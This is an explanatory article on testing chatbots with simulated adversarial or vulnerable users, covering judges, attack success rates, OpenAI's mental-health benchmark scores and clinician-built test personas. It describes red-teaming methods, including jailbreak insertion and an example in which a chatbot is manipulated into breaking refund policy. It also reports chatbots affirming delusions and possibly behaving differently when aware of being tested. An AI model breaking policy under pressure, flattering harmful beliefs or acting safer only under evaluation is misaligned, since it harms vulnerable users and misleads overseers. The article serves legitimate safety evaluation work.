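# Adversarial conversation simulation: testing chatbots with simulated users before release

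## How a simulated adversarial conversation works

In adversarial conversation simulation, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plays a difficult, vulnerable or malicious user and holds a whole conversation with the chatbot being tested. A judge, usually another language model, then scores the chatbot's replies for harm. The method is a form of red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Developers run these tests on models before release, and outside researchers run them on chatbots already in public use.

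Some chatbot failures appear only after several exchanges. Many testers send the chatbot a list of forbidden questions, but this can miss those failures because a list cannot follow up on an answer. Human testers can follow up, but they are slow and expensive, and a few dozen of them will not think of everything. A simulated user can also follow up, and it can hold thousands of conversations overnight.

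### The parts and the loop

The chatbot being tested is called the *target*. A language model called the *simulator* writes the user's side of the conversation, and a model or person called the *judge* scores the target's replies. Before the conversation starts, a tester writes a *harm policy*, which states what counts as a bad reply, and a *persona*, which describes the user the simulator will play. The persona may cover the user's age, circumstances and writing style, and it often comes with a goal that the target never sees.

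The test then runs as a loop:

1. The simulator reads the persona and the goal and writes an opening message.
2. The target replies, as it would to any user.
3. The simulator reads the reply and writes the next message in response.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the conversation reaches a set length or the simulator ends it.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it against the harm policy.

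One user message and the target's reply to it make up a *turn*.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a platform for measuring how AI systems affect people, defines the loop formally. After t turns, the record of the conversation is Hₜ = ((u₁, v₁), …, (uₜ, vₜ)), where each u is a user message and each v is the target's reply. The simulator writes the next message from this record, a persona p, a hidden adversarial goal ℓ and instructions on what to probe. The platform uses the same simulator, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the same prompt templates for every target, so that differences in scores should come from the target rather than the simulator. However, it runs only one conversation of at most six turns for each pairing of scenario and target, so the result for any single pairing depends a good deal on chance.

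### A refund that the chatbot may not promise

Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that isn't allowed to promise refunds more than 30 days after a purchase. It can offer a repair or pass the customer to a staff member. Under the one-sentence harm policy, a reply fails if it promises a refund after those 30 days. The persona is Dana, who bought a kettle 36 days ago, writes short, irritable messages, and wants the chatbot to promise a refund in writing.

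Writing as Dana, the simulator complains that the kettle leaks and asks for her money back. The target apologises, explains the time limit and offers a repair. The persona doesn't mention repairs, but the offer is now part of the simulator's input, so Dana turns it down and adds that the shop took a week to answer her first email. The target agrees that the delay was the shop's fault and offers the repair again. Dana uses this admission to argue that the week should not count, which brings the total to 29 days. She asks for confirmation of the refund, and the target confirms it.

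The judge passes the first two replies and fails the third. The tester has learned that the chatbot can break the rule by conceding a small point and then accepting the conclusion that follows from it. A single blunt demand for a refund on day 36 would probably not have revealed this failure.

Researchers run harmless tests like this. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) describes τ-Bench, a 2024 benchmark in which a language model plays an airline or retail customer to test whether a chatbot follows company policy. Safety tests work in much the same way, but their harm policy covers more serious matters, such as encouragement of self-harm.

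### Attackers and vulnerable users

Dana is a mild example of an attacker, a person who keeps pushing for something the target should refuse. A simulator that plays this part is called an *attacker model*. Testers usually create one by giving a model instructions, though some developers now train a model specifically for the job.

The other kind of user may come to harm without trying to get around a safeguard. For example, a person may mention in passing that they have stopped sleeping and see no point in next week, and the chatbot may miss the hint or agree with them.

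The judge therefore has to check for different things depending on the simulated user. With an attacker, it mainly checks whether the target gave out something it should have withheld, while with a vulnerable user it also checks whether the target noticed signs of risk. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) runs 20-turn conversations in which the judge first rates each user message on a five-step scale, from no sign of risk to a suicidal act. It then classifies each reply as recognising the risk, recognising part of it, or missing it. Separate flags mark harmful behaviour and seven kinds of protective behaviour, such as offering safety resources and encouraging contact with other people. A cheerful, accurate and polite reply can count as a miss, even though a judge looking only for forbidden content would pass it.

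Both parts are hard for an ordinary commercial model to play because its developers have trained it to be courteous and avoid dangerous subjects. For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), two researchers read trial conversations from several candidate simulators, looking for one that could stay in role on sensitive subjects without refusing or pointing the chatbot to a helpline. They chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Early simulated users in *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety evaluation for mental health chatbots, were too polished and polite. They wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, sometimes described their own state of mind between asterisks, and thanked the chatbot profusely. The designers added instructions on style and told the simulator to end the conversation once the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer. Many conversations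 then ended in apparent frustration, which is closer to how people leave chatbots.

Such choices depend largely on someone's sense of what a real user sounds like. ImpactBench was more systematic than most, having five internal experts rate six candidate simulators for realism across ten scenarios without knowing which model had written what. But the experts were judging whether messages seemed plausible, and people in distress may not actually write that way.

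A single test can combine both kinds of user. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which covers chatbots that play a friend or partner, gives the simulator an everyday persona and adds instructions to probe one weakness. The resulting conversation reads like one in which an ordinary user drifts towards trouble by chance.

### Static and dynamic tests

In a *static test*, the prompt or the earlier dialogue is fixed, and only the target's next reply is new. The shop could save the conversation with Dana up to her third message, show it to a different chatbot and ask for the next reply. Every chatbot would face the same words, and the shop could repeat the test next year. But the second chatbot might never have conceded the point about the delay. It would have to continue from another model's concession, and the test would miss the mistakes it would have made if it had written all the replies itself. The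 fixed dialogue can also come from real users' chats, which OpenAI replays to new models.

In a *dynamic test*, each simulated message depends on what the target has just said, as in the loop above. This is closer to how people talk, and it lets the simulator exploit an opening when one appears. But it makes results harder to compare, because two targets no longer get the same test, and a single target will get different conversations on different days. Keeping the simulator and its instructions constant reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a target that replies differently will get different questions.

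### What the scores measure

A judge can score each reply or the conversation as a whole, and the results can differ. Two of the three replies to Dana were fine, but the conversation ended with a forbidden promise. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, gives the example of a support chatbot that sends a password-reset link, is told that nothing has arrived, and sends the link twice more. The last reply is polite and takes action, so it scores well on its own, but over the whole conversation the chatbot has repeated a step that had already failed. When setting up an evaluation of an AI agent in Foundry, the tester chooses whether to evaluate full conversations or individual turns.

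The most common summary number is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of test cases in which the target gives a reply that the judge considers harmful. If the shop runs 200 conversations and 30 end in a forbidden promise, the rate is 15%. CompanionSafe calculates it at several conversation lengths. It gives each dialogue i a label yᵢ⁽ᴷ⁾, which is 1 if the judge finds the dialogue unsafe at a length of K turns and 0 otherwise, and ASR@K is the share of dialogues labeled 1. A rate that rises with K suggests that the target weakens as the conversation goes on. When the simulated users are vulnerable people, the number is best read as a failure rate, since nobody in those conversations is attacking.

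An attack success rate means little without the *attempt budget*, the number of tries an attacker gets against one target and one goal. If each try against a chatbot has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Two testers could therefore report 5% and 40% for the same chatbot and both be correct.

A percentage alone can mislead for other reasons too. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out that the rate describes one session and may differ in another, so they suggest repeating the run and treating the results as a sample. They also warn against comparing different applications by rate alone. A banking chatbot should be tested with questions about banking, because a low rate on irrelevant questions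 is not reassuring.

The judge also makes mistakes, and these matter most when real failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 conversations are truly harmful and the judge wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 30 false alarms and catch at most 10 real cases, so the reported failure rate will be up to four times the true one. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark that keeps simulator, target and judge separate and scores every turn, repeats part of its scoring with a judge from a different model family. This is a sensible check for the biases of one family, though it cannot catch errors that both judges share.

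*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort the score because it may change how the target behaves. If a target is more careful under test than with real users, the test will make it look safer than it is. CompanionSafe guards against the most obvious leak by keeping its target "test-blind". The target receives the description of the character it plays, the dialogue so far and a fixed cue to respond, but never the harm category, the pressure instructions or the scoring criteria. The simulated messages can still look artificial. For example, a target might well have noticed the odd asterisks and effusive thanks in messages from the early VERA-MH users.

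### From crowdworkers to models

People originally did the simulator's job. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, a Facebook AI Research study, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a set of chatbots while trying to goad them into unsafe replies. The crowdworkers labelled each reply during the conversation, and three other people checked the labels. The 5,784 conversations contained 78,874 messages, or about seven from each side per conversation. Roughly 40% of all messages were offensive, and the chatbots had written a third of those, so roughly one chatbot reply in four was offensive. A chatbot's score was its number of unsafe replies.

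The same project produced an early static test. Crowdworkers differ in skill and improve with practice, so it is hard to compare a chatbot tested by beginners with one tested by experienced workers. Xu and colleagues therefore set aside 180 of the dialogues and had each new model write only the next reply, which human evaluators then judged. They drew the dialogues from many chatbots so that the set would not be biased towards one chatbot's weaknesses.

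A year later, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model instead of crowdworkers to write the test questions. The researchers argued that hand-written tests are expensive, which limits their number and variety. They cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into racist posts, an attack Microsoft had not foreseen. In their method, developed at DeepMind, one language model writes a question, the target answers it, and a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text into categories, labels the answer as offensive or not. The method still relied indirectly on crowdworkers, because the classifier was trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data.

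The target chatbot was built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that also wrote the questions. With only a one-line prompt, Gopher produced half a million questions, and the classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for offensive replies from the target, and the share of offensive replies rose above 40%. But this version mostly repeated one successful theme, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

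To limit this collapse, the training penalized drifting from the original model's way of writing. A heavier penalty gave more varied questions and fewer offensive replies. At one setting, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those of the paid crowdworkers. Testers still face this trade-off between hard questions, which show how badly a chatbot can fail, and varied ones, which show how many ways it can fail.

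Nearly all of these results concerned single questions, but in a last experiment the two models talked to each other for up to eight turns, in 4,000 dialogues for each way of prompting the simulator. With every adversarial method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and a run of offensive replies made the next one more likely. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the crowdworkers' data. The crowdworkers' opening questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the models. Each approach tended to find failures that the other missed, and the study did not conclude that people had become unnecessary. Perez and colleagues also saw that outsiders could use the same method to attack a released chatbot and would need to succeed only once, which leaves the developer with the main advantage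 of being able to use it first.

### The method as a product

By 2024, developers could get the simulator as a ready-made service. Microsoft's *Generate adversarial simulations for safety evaluation* documents AdversarialSimulator, a tool that uses a Microsoft-hosted GPT-4 model with its safety behaviours turned off to play the hostile user. The developer writes a short function that passes each message to their own application and returns the reply, picks a scenario, and receives the transcripts for scoring. The scenarios include question answering, search, summarisation and conversation, the last with up to 1,018 simulated conversations. An optional setting inserts a jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat the model's safeguards, into the first turn. Microsoft advises running the test once with the jailbreak and once without it, to measure how far it weakens the application.

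Despite the name, the tool simulates only one turn by default. According to Microsoft's *Generate synthetic and simulated data for evaluation (preview)*, a later version of the page, only the conversation scenario can run longer. The later version also lets a tester fix the random seed so that every run begins from the same set of opening messages, which partly addresses the difficulty of comparing results from dynamic tests.

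AdversarialSimulator is now a legacy tool. In its Japanese documentation, Microsoft lists it under the "classic" version of Foundry and supports it only for an older type of project. Microsoft (2025) released its nearest successor, the AI Red Teaming Agent, as a public preview in April 2025. That November, Microsoft (2025) extended the tool to cover the risks of AI agents, such as leaking sensitive data or taking prohibited actions. The newer tool starts with a set of attack objectives, disguises or escalates them with techniques from PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming software, and reports an attack success rate. A language model fine-tuned for the purpose plays the attacker. Foundry also has a separate preview feature, conversation simulation, which takes a description of a scenario and simulates a user discussing it with the developer's agent.

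Microsoft acknowledges as a limitation that its AI Red Teaming Agent's runs represent only adversarial users. A 15% attack success rate therefore does not mean that 15% of customers will receive a harmful reply. To estimate the share who will, a developer would also need to know how many customers behave like the simulated attacker, which the simulation does not measure.

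## OpenAI's mental health tests with adversarial simulated users

OpenAI tests the models behind ChatGPT in simulated conversations about delusions and mania, emotional attachment to the chatbot, and self-harm. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI publishes the scores in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. It calls the tests "Dynamic Mental Health Benchmarks with Adversarial User Simulations" and developed them from static tests it introduced in the autumn of 2025.

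### The static tests of October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published later that month, compares the updated model with the August version on two new tests. The mental health test covers conversations in which the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. The emotional reliance test covers unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. In both, a language model judges whether the tested model's reply breaks OpenAI's policy, and a score of 1.000 means no reply did.

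The mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 to 0.976. Scores on two older self-harm tests rose less, from 0.874 to 0.933 for users' intent to harm themselves and from 0.805 to 0.890 for self-harm instructions.

The jump from 0.273 is less dramatic than it looks because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was almost bound to score low. The error rates therefore don't represent average use, as OpenAI warns, and 0.273 doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of its conversations with people in psychosis. Still, the mental health test contained more than 1,000 conversations, according to OpenAI's blog post about the update, so the improvement is too large to be chance.

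OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the company's static test conversations as typically very long and seeded with bad replies from earlier models. For example, the target might take over after an earlier model has spent ten messages agreeing that a user's neighbours are sending him signals through the television. This tests whether the target can recover from another model's mistakes.

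### The move to simulated users

By December 2025, scores on the mental health test were close to the maximum. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reports a score of 0.995 for GPT-5.2 Instant. When nearly every reply passes, a test is saturated and can't show whether the next model is better.

The dynamic tests first appeared three months later, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 3 March. OpenAI says it introduced them because of saturation and because some problems may emerge only over a long exchange. The tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and use simulated users that OpenAI describes as "realistic, yet adversarial". OpenAI stopped reporting static scores for the first two but kept a static self-harm test alongside the dynamic one. Later cards include a separate multi-turn jailbreak test, in which the simulated user seeks harmful help.

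OpenAI changed the scoring at the same time. In the static tests, the judge looks only at the final reply. In the dynamic tests, it checks every message from the target, and the score is the share of those messages that break no policy. The description is slightly confusing because OpenAI first says it checks whether "any assistant response violates policy", which sounds like a pass or fail for the whole conversation, but then defines the metric as a share of messages.

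The old and new scores are therefore on different scales. If a target gives nine good replies and then a bad one, the static rule would score the conversation 0, while the dynamic rule would score it 0.9. OpenAI adopted simulated users partly to catch failures that come late in a conversation, but the new score averages a late failure with the good replies before it, so the failure has less effect on the result.

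This may be why some models score higher on the supposedly harder test. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, scored 0.684 on the static mental health test, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.753 for it on the dynamic one. OpenAI calls the dynamic tests more rigorous than the static ones. They may well be, but nobody can tell from the scores. The switch also didn't end saturation for every model, since GPT-5.2 Instant already had a perfect 1.000 on mental health in the first card with dynamic scores.

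### The scores in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, compares four successive versions of the company's fast everyday model:

| Model | Mental health | Self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.995 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.963 |

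GPT-5.5 Instant did much better than GPT-5.1 Instant on mental health and self-harm, and slightly worse on emotional reliance. The share of messages that broke the self-harm policy was 8.7%, down from 15.8% for GPT-5.1 Instant but more than triple the 2.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI itself compares GPT-5.5 Instant with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, and calls the two largely comparable.

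The scores of OpenAI's reasoning models have changed more sharply. The July card for GPT-5.6 lists mental health scores of 0.985 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 0.820 for GPT-5.5 and 0.991 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. Their self-harm scores are 0.977, 0.868 and 0.856, respectively. OpenAI does not comment on these figures. They suggest that the dynamic tests can still distinguish between models, and that a newer model can do considerably worse on one of these subjects than the one it replaces.

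It is risky to follow a model's score from one card to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, contains new self-harm scores for two of the models above:

| Self-harm score | March card | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.845 | 0.842 | not listed |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.920 | 0.976 | not listed |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.816 |
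| GPT-5.5 Instant | not listed | 0.913 | 0.839 |

The failure share of GPT-5.3 Instant rose from 7.6% in May to 18.4% in August. OpenAI explains that it scores the latest versions of older models and that its policies, judges and test data change over time. It advises readers not to compare scores from different cards. A reader who did so could conclude that three new versions had brought no improvement, because GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower in August than GPT-5.1 Instant did in May.

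OpenAI kept the dynamic tests when it moved to the GPT-6 family. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no statistically significant difference from their predecessors. In two October cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added another test, MentalHealthBench, alongside the dynamic tests.

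### From messages to conversations

A self-harm score of 0.913 means that 8.7% of the target's messages broke the policy. The share of conversations that went wrong could be very different, because it depends on how those messages are spread across conversations.

Suppose that every simulated conversation contains ten replies. If replies fail independently, the chance that all ten are clean is 0.913¹⁰, or about 40%. If the target instead gets either all ten replies wrong or none, about 91% of conversations are clean. If no conversation has more than one bad reply, 87% have exactly one and only 13% are clean.

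With a score of s and n replies per conversation, the share of clean conversations can be anywhere from 1 − n(1 − s), or zero if that is negative, to s. If replies fail independently, the share is sⁿ, which falls quickly as conversations get longer. With a score of 0.913 and 20 replies, it is about 16%.

OpenAI does not report how failures are distributed across conversations, but they probably cluster to some extent. Perez and colleagues found that a run of offensive replies made another more likely, and a chatbot that has just agreed with a delusion will often keep agreeing. If failures do partly cluster, the share of ten-reply conversations with no failures would be between 40% and 91%.

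How failures are spread across conversations can also change which of two models looks safer. Imagine 100 conversations of ten replies each. Model A makes one mistake in each of 50 conversations and none in the rest, so it scores 0.950. Model B fails in every reply of six conversations and never in the other 94, so it scores 0.940. Model A scores higher but fails in far more conversations. A tester worried about any single bad message would prefer model B, while one worried about a user spending an hour with a chatbot that reinforces a delusion would prefer model A. OpenAI could help both testers by also reporting the share of conversations with at least one violation and the share with several.

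### Test scores and real use

OpenAI also measures how its models behave with real users. Before a full launch, it runs A/B tests, giving some users the new model and others the old one, and compares how often each model gives an undesired reply. OpenAI calls these measurements "online" and tests on prepared or simulated conversations "offline".

OpenAI's offline tests and online measurements sometimes give conflicting results. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than the October version of GPT-5 Instant on the static mental health test, 0.883 against 0.944, while early online measurements showed a slight improvement. Statistical confidence in that improvement was low, so it may not have been real. The conflict was clearer for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Its emotional reliance score fell from 0.812 to 0.785 offline, but OpenAI found an improvement online with high statistical confidence.

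Both results can be correct because they measure different things. According to OpenAI, online measurements show how common a problem is in actual use and reflect changes in how people behave with the model. The offline conversations are closer to a worst case. If a model got better at ordinary conversations with sad users but worse at rare ones with users deep in psychosis, its online results would improve while its offline results would worsen.

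OpenAI's offline tests and online measurements continued to disagree after it introduced simulated users. In March 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in both the static and the dynamic test, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesired self-harm replies online. The clearest case came in August, when the updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced, so the share of bad messages tripled. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant, but it again saw no increase online and released the model. In March, May and August, OpenAI said it would investigate the differences between its offline and online results.

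OpenAI saw no increase in undesired replies in its early online results, but it attaches wide error bars to them because such replies are extremely rare on these subjects and A/B tests are fairly small. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 is bad and that a test collects 50,000 replies from each model. The old model would produce about five bad replies. A new model that was 50% worse would produce seven or eight, and chance alone often causes a difference of that size, so the test could easily miss a real deterioration.

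OpenAI seems to have given the online result more weight in August than the simulated one. That would be reasonable if the A/B test was large enough to detect a tripling, but the company doesn't give its size. For self-harm, there is also a case for giving the simulated result more weight, because a worst-case test concentrates on the tiny share of conversations in which a bad reply could contribute to a death. OpenAI also estimates rates of bad replies before release by replaying real conversations to new models, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. This method avoids some of the problems of the other two.

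### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for outside researchers to repeat its tests. It doesn't name the simulator or say whether it used the same one throughout 2026. It describes the conversations as extended but doesn't give their length, so outsiders can't convert the per-message scores into per-conversation rates, even if they assume the scores are independent of one another. ImpactBench, by contrast, names its simulator and limits conversations to six turns.

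The cards also omit the number of simulated conversations. In May, OpenAI described the fall in the emotional reliance score from 0.995 to 0.963 as not statistically significant. If each reply were an independent trial, a standard test at the 5% level would find that fall significant with about 250 replies per model. The sample may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have used a stricter threshold. The bad replies may also have come from a few conversations, in which case even a large number of replies would carry little information. If the sample was small or the bad replies were clustered, the scores are not reliable to the third decimal place.

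OpenAI doesn't report how often the judge's ratings match clinicians' ratings. The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies for the October 2025 update themselves disagreed up to 29% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. A score of 0.999 means the judge flagged only one message in a thousand, so it rarely raises false alarms. But a judge that missed most of the bad replies could produce the same score.

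OpenAI also credits the simulated users with "continued improvements in safety performance", which implies that its staff use the results while developing new models. This is a sensible use of a test, but it makes the final score harder to interpret, because a model can improve on familiar simulated users without improving as much on unfamiliar people. Testers usually guard against this by keeping some cases back until the end, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it does so.

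OpenAI has a good reason to keep the personas private. Published personas can end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well because they had trained on the test. But OpenAI could publish the number of conversations, their length and the judge's error rate without revealing any messages.

The largest unknown is what the simulated users are like. OpenAI doesn't describe their ages, symptoms or ways of writing, explain what makes them adversarial, or state whether clinicians wrote them or checked that they sound like patients. A user who announces a plan to end their life is much easier to recognise as at risk than one who mentions in passing that they are giving away possessions, so a high score with the first kind of user is weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond to the second.

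## Simulated patients and teenagers written by clinicians

OpenAI doesn't show outsiders its simulated users. Three research groups have described theirs in enough detail to examine, and in all three projects clinicians decided what the users should be like. SIM-VAIL, a February 2026 project led by psychiatrists in London and Oxford, covers five kinds of psychiatric vulnerability. VERA-MH, from the American mental health company Spring Health, covers suicide risk in adults. SAFE-Teen, a November 2026 project from Stanford University and Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, covers users aged 13 to 17.

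### How clinicians designed the users

In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created SIM-VAIL's 30 personas by pairing each of five vulnerabilities with each of six intents. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which here means a strong fear of being abandoned. The intent is what the user wants the chatbot to do: confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance, become a close companion, treat symptoms as trivial, or treat them as admirable.

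Each persona is a paragraph of instructions. One describes a depressed user who has come to see their suffering as a sign of depth and invites the chatbot to agree. The instructions forbid asking directly for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot can't do well simply by refusing. It has to recognize when ordinary kindness is doing harm. For example, if a person with OCD asks whether a door handle is clean, reassurance brings relief for a while but makes them more likely to ask again.

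Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated all 30 personas without special prompting to bypass its safety training. The conversations ran on Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing software. Each persona talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten turns each.

VERA-MH has only ten personas, also written by clinicians. Each has a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and a level of disclosure, which sets how openly the user talks about that risk. The personas with no risk test whether a chatbot raises false alarms. The validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, February 2026), ran every persona with three simulators against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

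*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most elaborate design. Twelve clinicians who treat adolescents wrote 106 scenarios, some based on real cases with the identifying details removed and others invented. Each scenario contains an opening message, facts the teenager may reveal later, the support available to them, and what a safe reply should include. A second clinician checked that the age, wording and level of risk sounded right. The researchers withhold the full scenarios because some involve abuse or requests for suicide methods, but they publish the scoring criteria, the prompts and several whole conversations.

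At certain points, the software copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different response from the simulated teenager. If the chatbot suggests talking to a parent, the teenager agrees in one copy and declines in the other. If the chatbot refuses a request, the teenager may accept the refusal, rephrase the request or push back with emotional pressure. If the chatbot asks about something the teenager has withheld, the teenager may answer openly, answer partially, evade the question or deny it.

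This design combines some advantages of static and dynamic tests. The conversation adapts to the target, but the copies share the same history up to the split, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from the teenager's response. Mock and colleagues ran 983 versions of the 106 scenarios against 18 chatbots, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions to the chatbot) identifying the user as a teenager. They scored 32,555 conversations of up to 20 turns.

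### Results by user and by chatbot

SIM-VAIL's main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions, 13 of them about mental health. The study's main measure is one of those 13, "concerning behavior". Scores on it were highest for users with psychosis or mania, lower for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for OCD. The chatbots did worst with users who wanted their condition admired or wanted to depend on the chatbot, and best with users who wanted reassurance.

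Results varied widely around these averages depending on the simulated user's condition and behaviour, which a test with one "mentally ill user" would not have shown. Users with OCD mostly received safe replies, except when they sought closeness or approval for a risky action. Replies were especially bad for depressed users who romanticised their suffering, manic users who played down their symptoms, and users with psychosis who wanted to rely on the chatbot.

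Among the nine chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, though Grok was an exception. Grok 3 and Grok 4 did particularly badly with manic users, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with users who sought dependence or admiration. The developers have since released newer models, so the differences between types of user probably matter more now than the ranking of chatbots.

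The winning chatbot also wrote the simulated users' messages, and a related Claude model scored the conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 score all the conversations again, and the two judges largely agreed. They also asked four of the tested chatbots to act as judges. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the journal's reviews and the researchers' answers, these models scored their own conversations 0.9 points lower on average than the other judges did. The gap was 1.8 points for Grok 4 but only 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so favouritism by the judge is unlikely to explain Claude's first place. The checks don't show whether a chatbot performs better when a copy of itself plays the user.

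In VERA-MH's 90 conversations, the chatbots failed mostly by omission. An automated judge found that in half of the conversations, the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger. In 23%, the chatbot neither suggested mental health care nor encouraged the user to contact someone they trusted. The chatbots gave information about possible suicide methods in only two conversations.

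SAFE-Teen's judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, applied 22 criteria and rated each relevant one as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. Across all the chatbots, the failure rate fell from 43.3% by default to 24.9% with the teen-aware prompt. The table shows 11 of the 18 chatbots. Its overall rates are calculated from Mock and colleagues' counts for three areas of risk. The last two columns cover one of these areas, acute harm, which includes suicide, self-harm, abuse and eating disorders.

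| Chatbot | All criteria, no prompt | All criteria, teen-aware prompt | Acute harm, no prompt | Acute harm, teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.4% | 17.0% | 23.0% | 18.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (extra-high effort) | 28.9% | 7.5% | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.3% | 16.1% | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.5% | 13.9% | 26.5% | 10.5% |
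| Mistral Large 4 | 37.6% | 25.8% | 32.9% | 23.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43.4% | 20.0% | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 53.9% | 31.7% | 43.9% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 43.6% | 51.8% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4% | 31.4% | 52.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.4% | 35.5% | 56.4% | 34.8% |

A chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario, even if it handles five versions well and only one badly. As with an attempt budget, more versions mean more chances to fail. Rates such as 43.3% are therefore useful for comparing chatbots, but they overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong.

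The models also ran with different amounts of reasoning, from little or none to the maximum, because Mock and colleagues tried to match the free versions of some popular chatbots. Muse Spark 1.3 failed 40.1% of the time with minimal reasoning and 28.9% with extra-high effort. Reasoning effort can't explain all of the differences between models, since Gemini 4 Argon ran at high effort and still did badly. The researchers also tested the models through APIs, and the apps that teenagers use may have extra safeguards.

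The teen-aware prompt instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence. It worked best on emotional dependence, where failures fell from 54% to 15%, although many of those replies improved only to a partial pass. It made no difference to indirect suicide risk, where the user gives warning signs without mentioning suicide. Chatbots failed that criterion 52% of the time with and without the prompt, so instructions about what to avoid seem not to make a chatbot better at recognising hints.

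### How the conversations went wrong

To track how risk changed during a conversation, Weilnhammer and colleagues also scored each turn separately. Their second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was given one user message and one reply at a time, without the earlier conversation. If its scores rise, the replies must have become worse, because earlier mistakes aren't visible to the judge. But this method misses harm that comes from repetition, as when a chatbot repeatedly reassures a person with OCD and each reassurance looks harmless on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the targets, so it scored its own replies in this part of the study.

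On average, replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, a gradual rise, an early rise that persisted, and a rise followed by recovery. These patterns overlap considerably. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect, this grouping scored 0.32, the best of those they tried.

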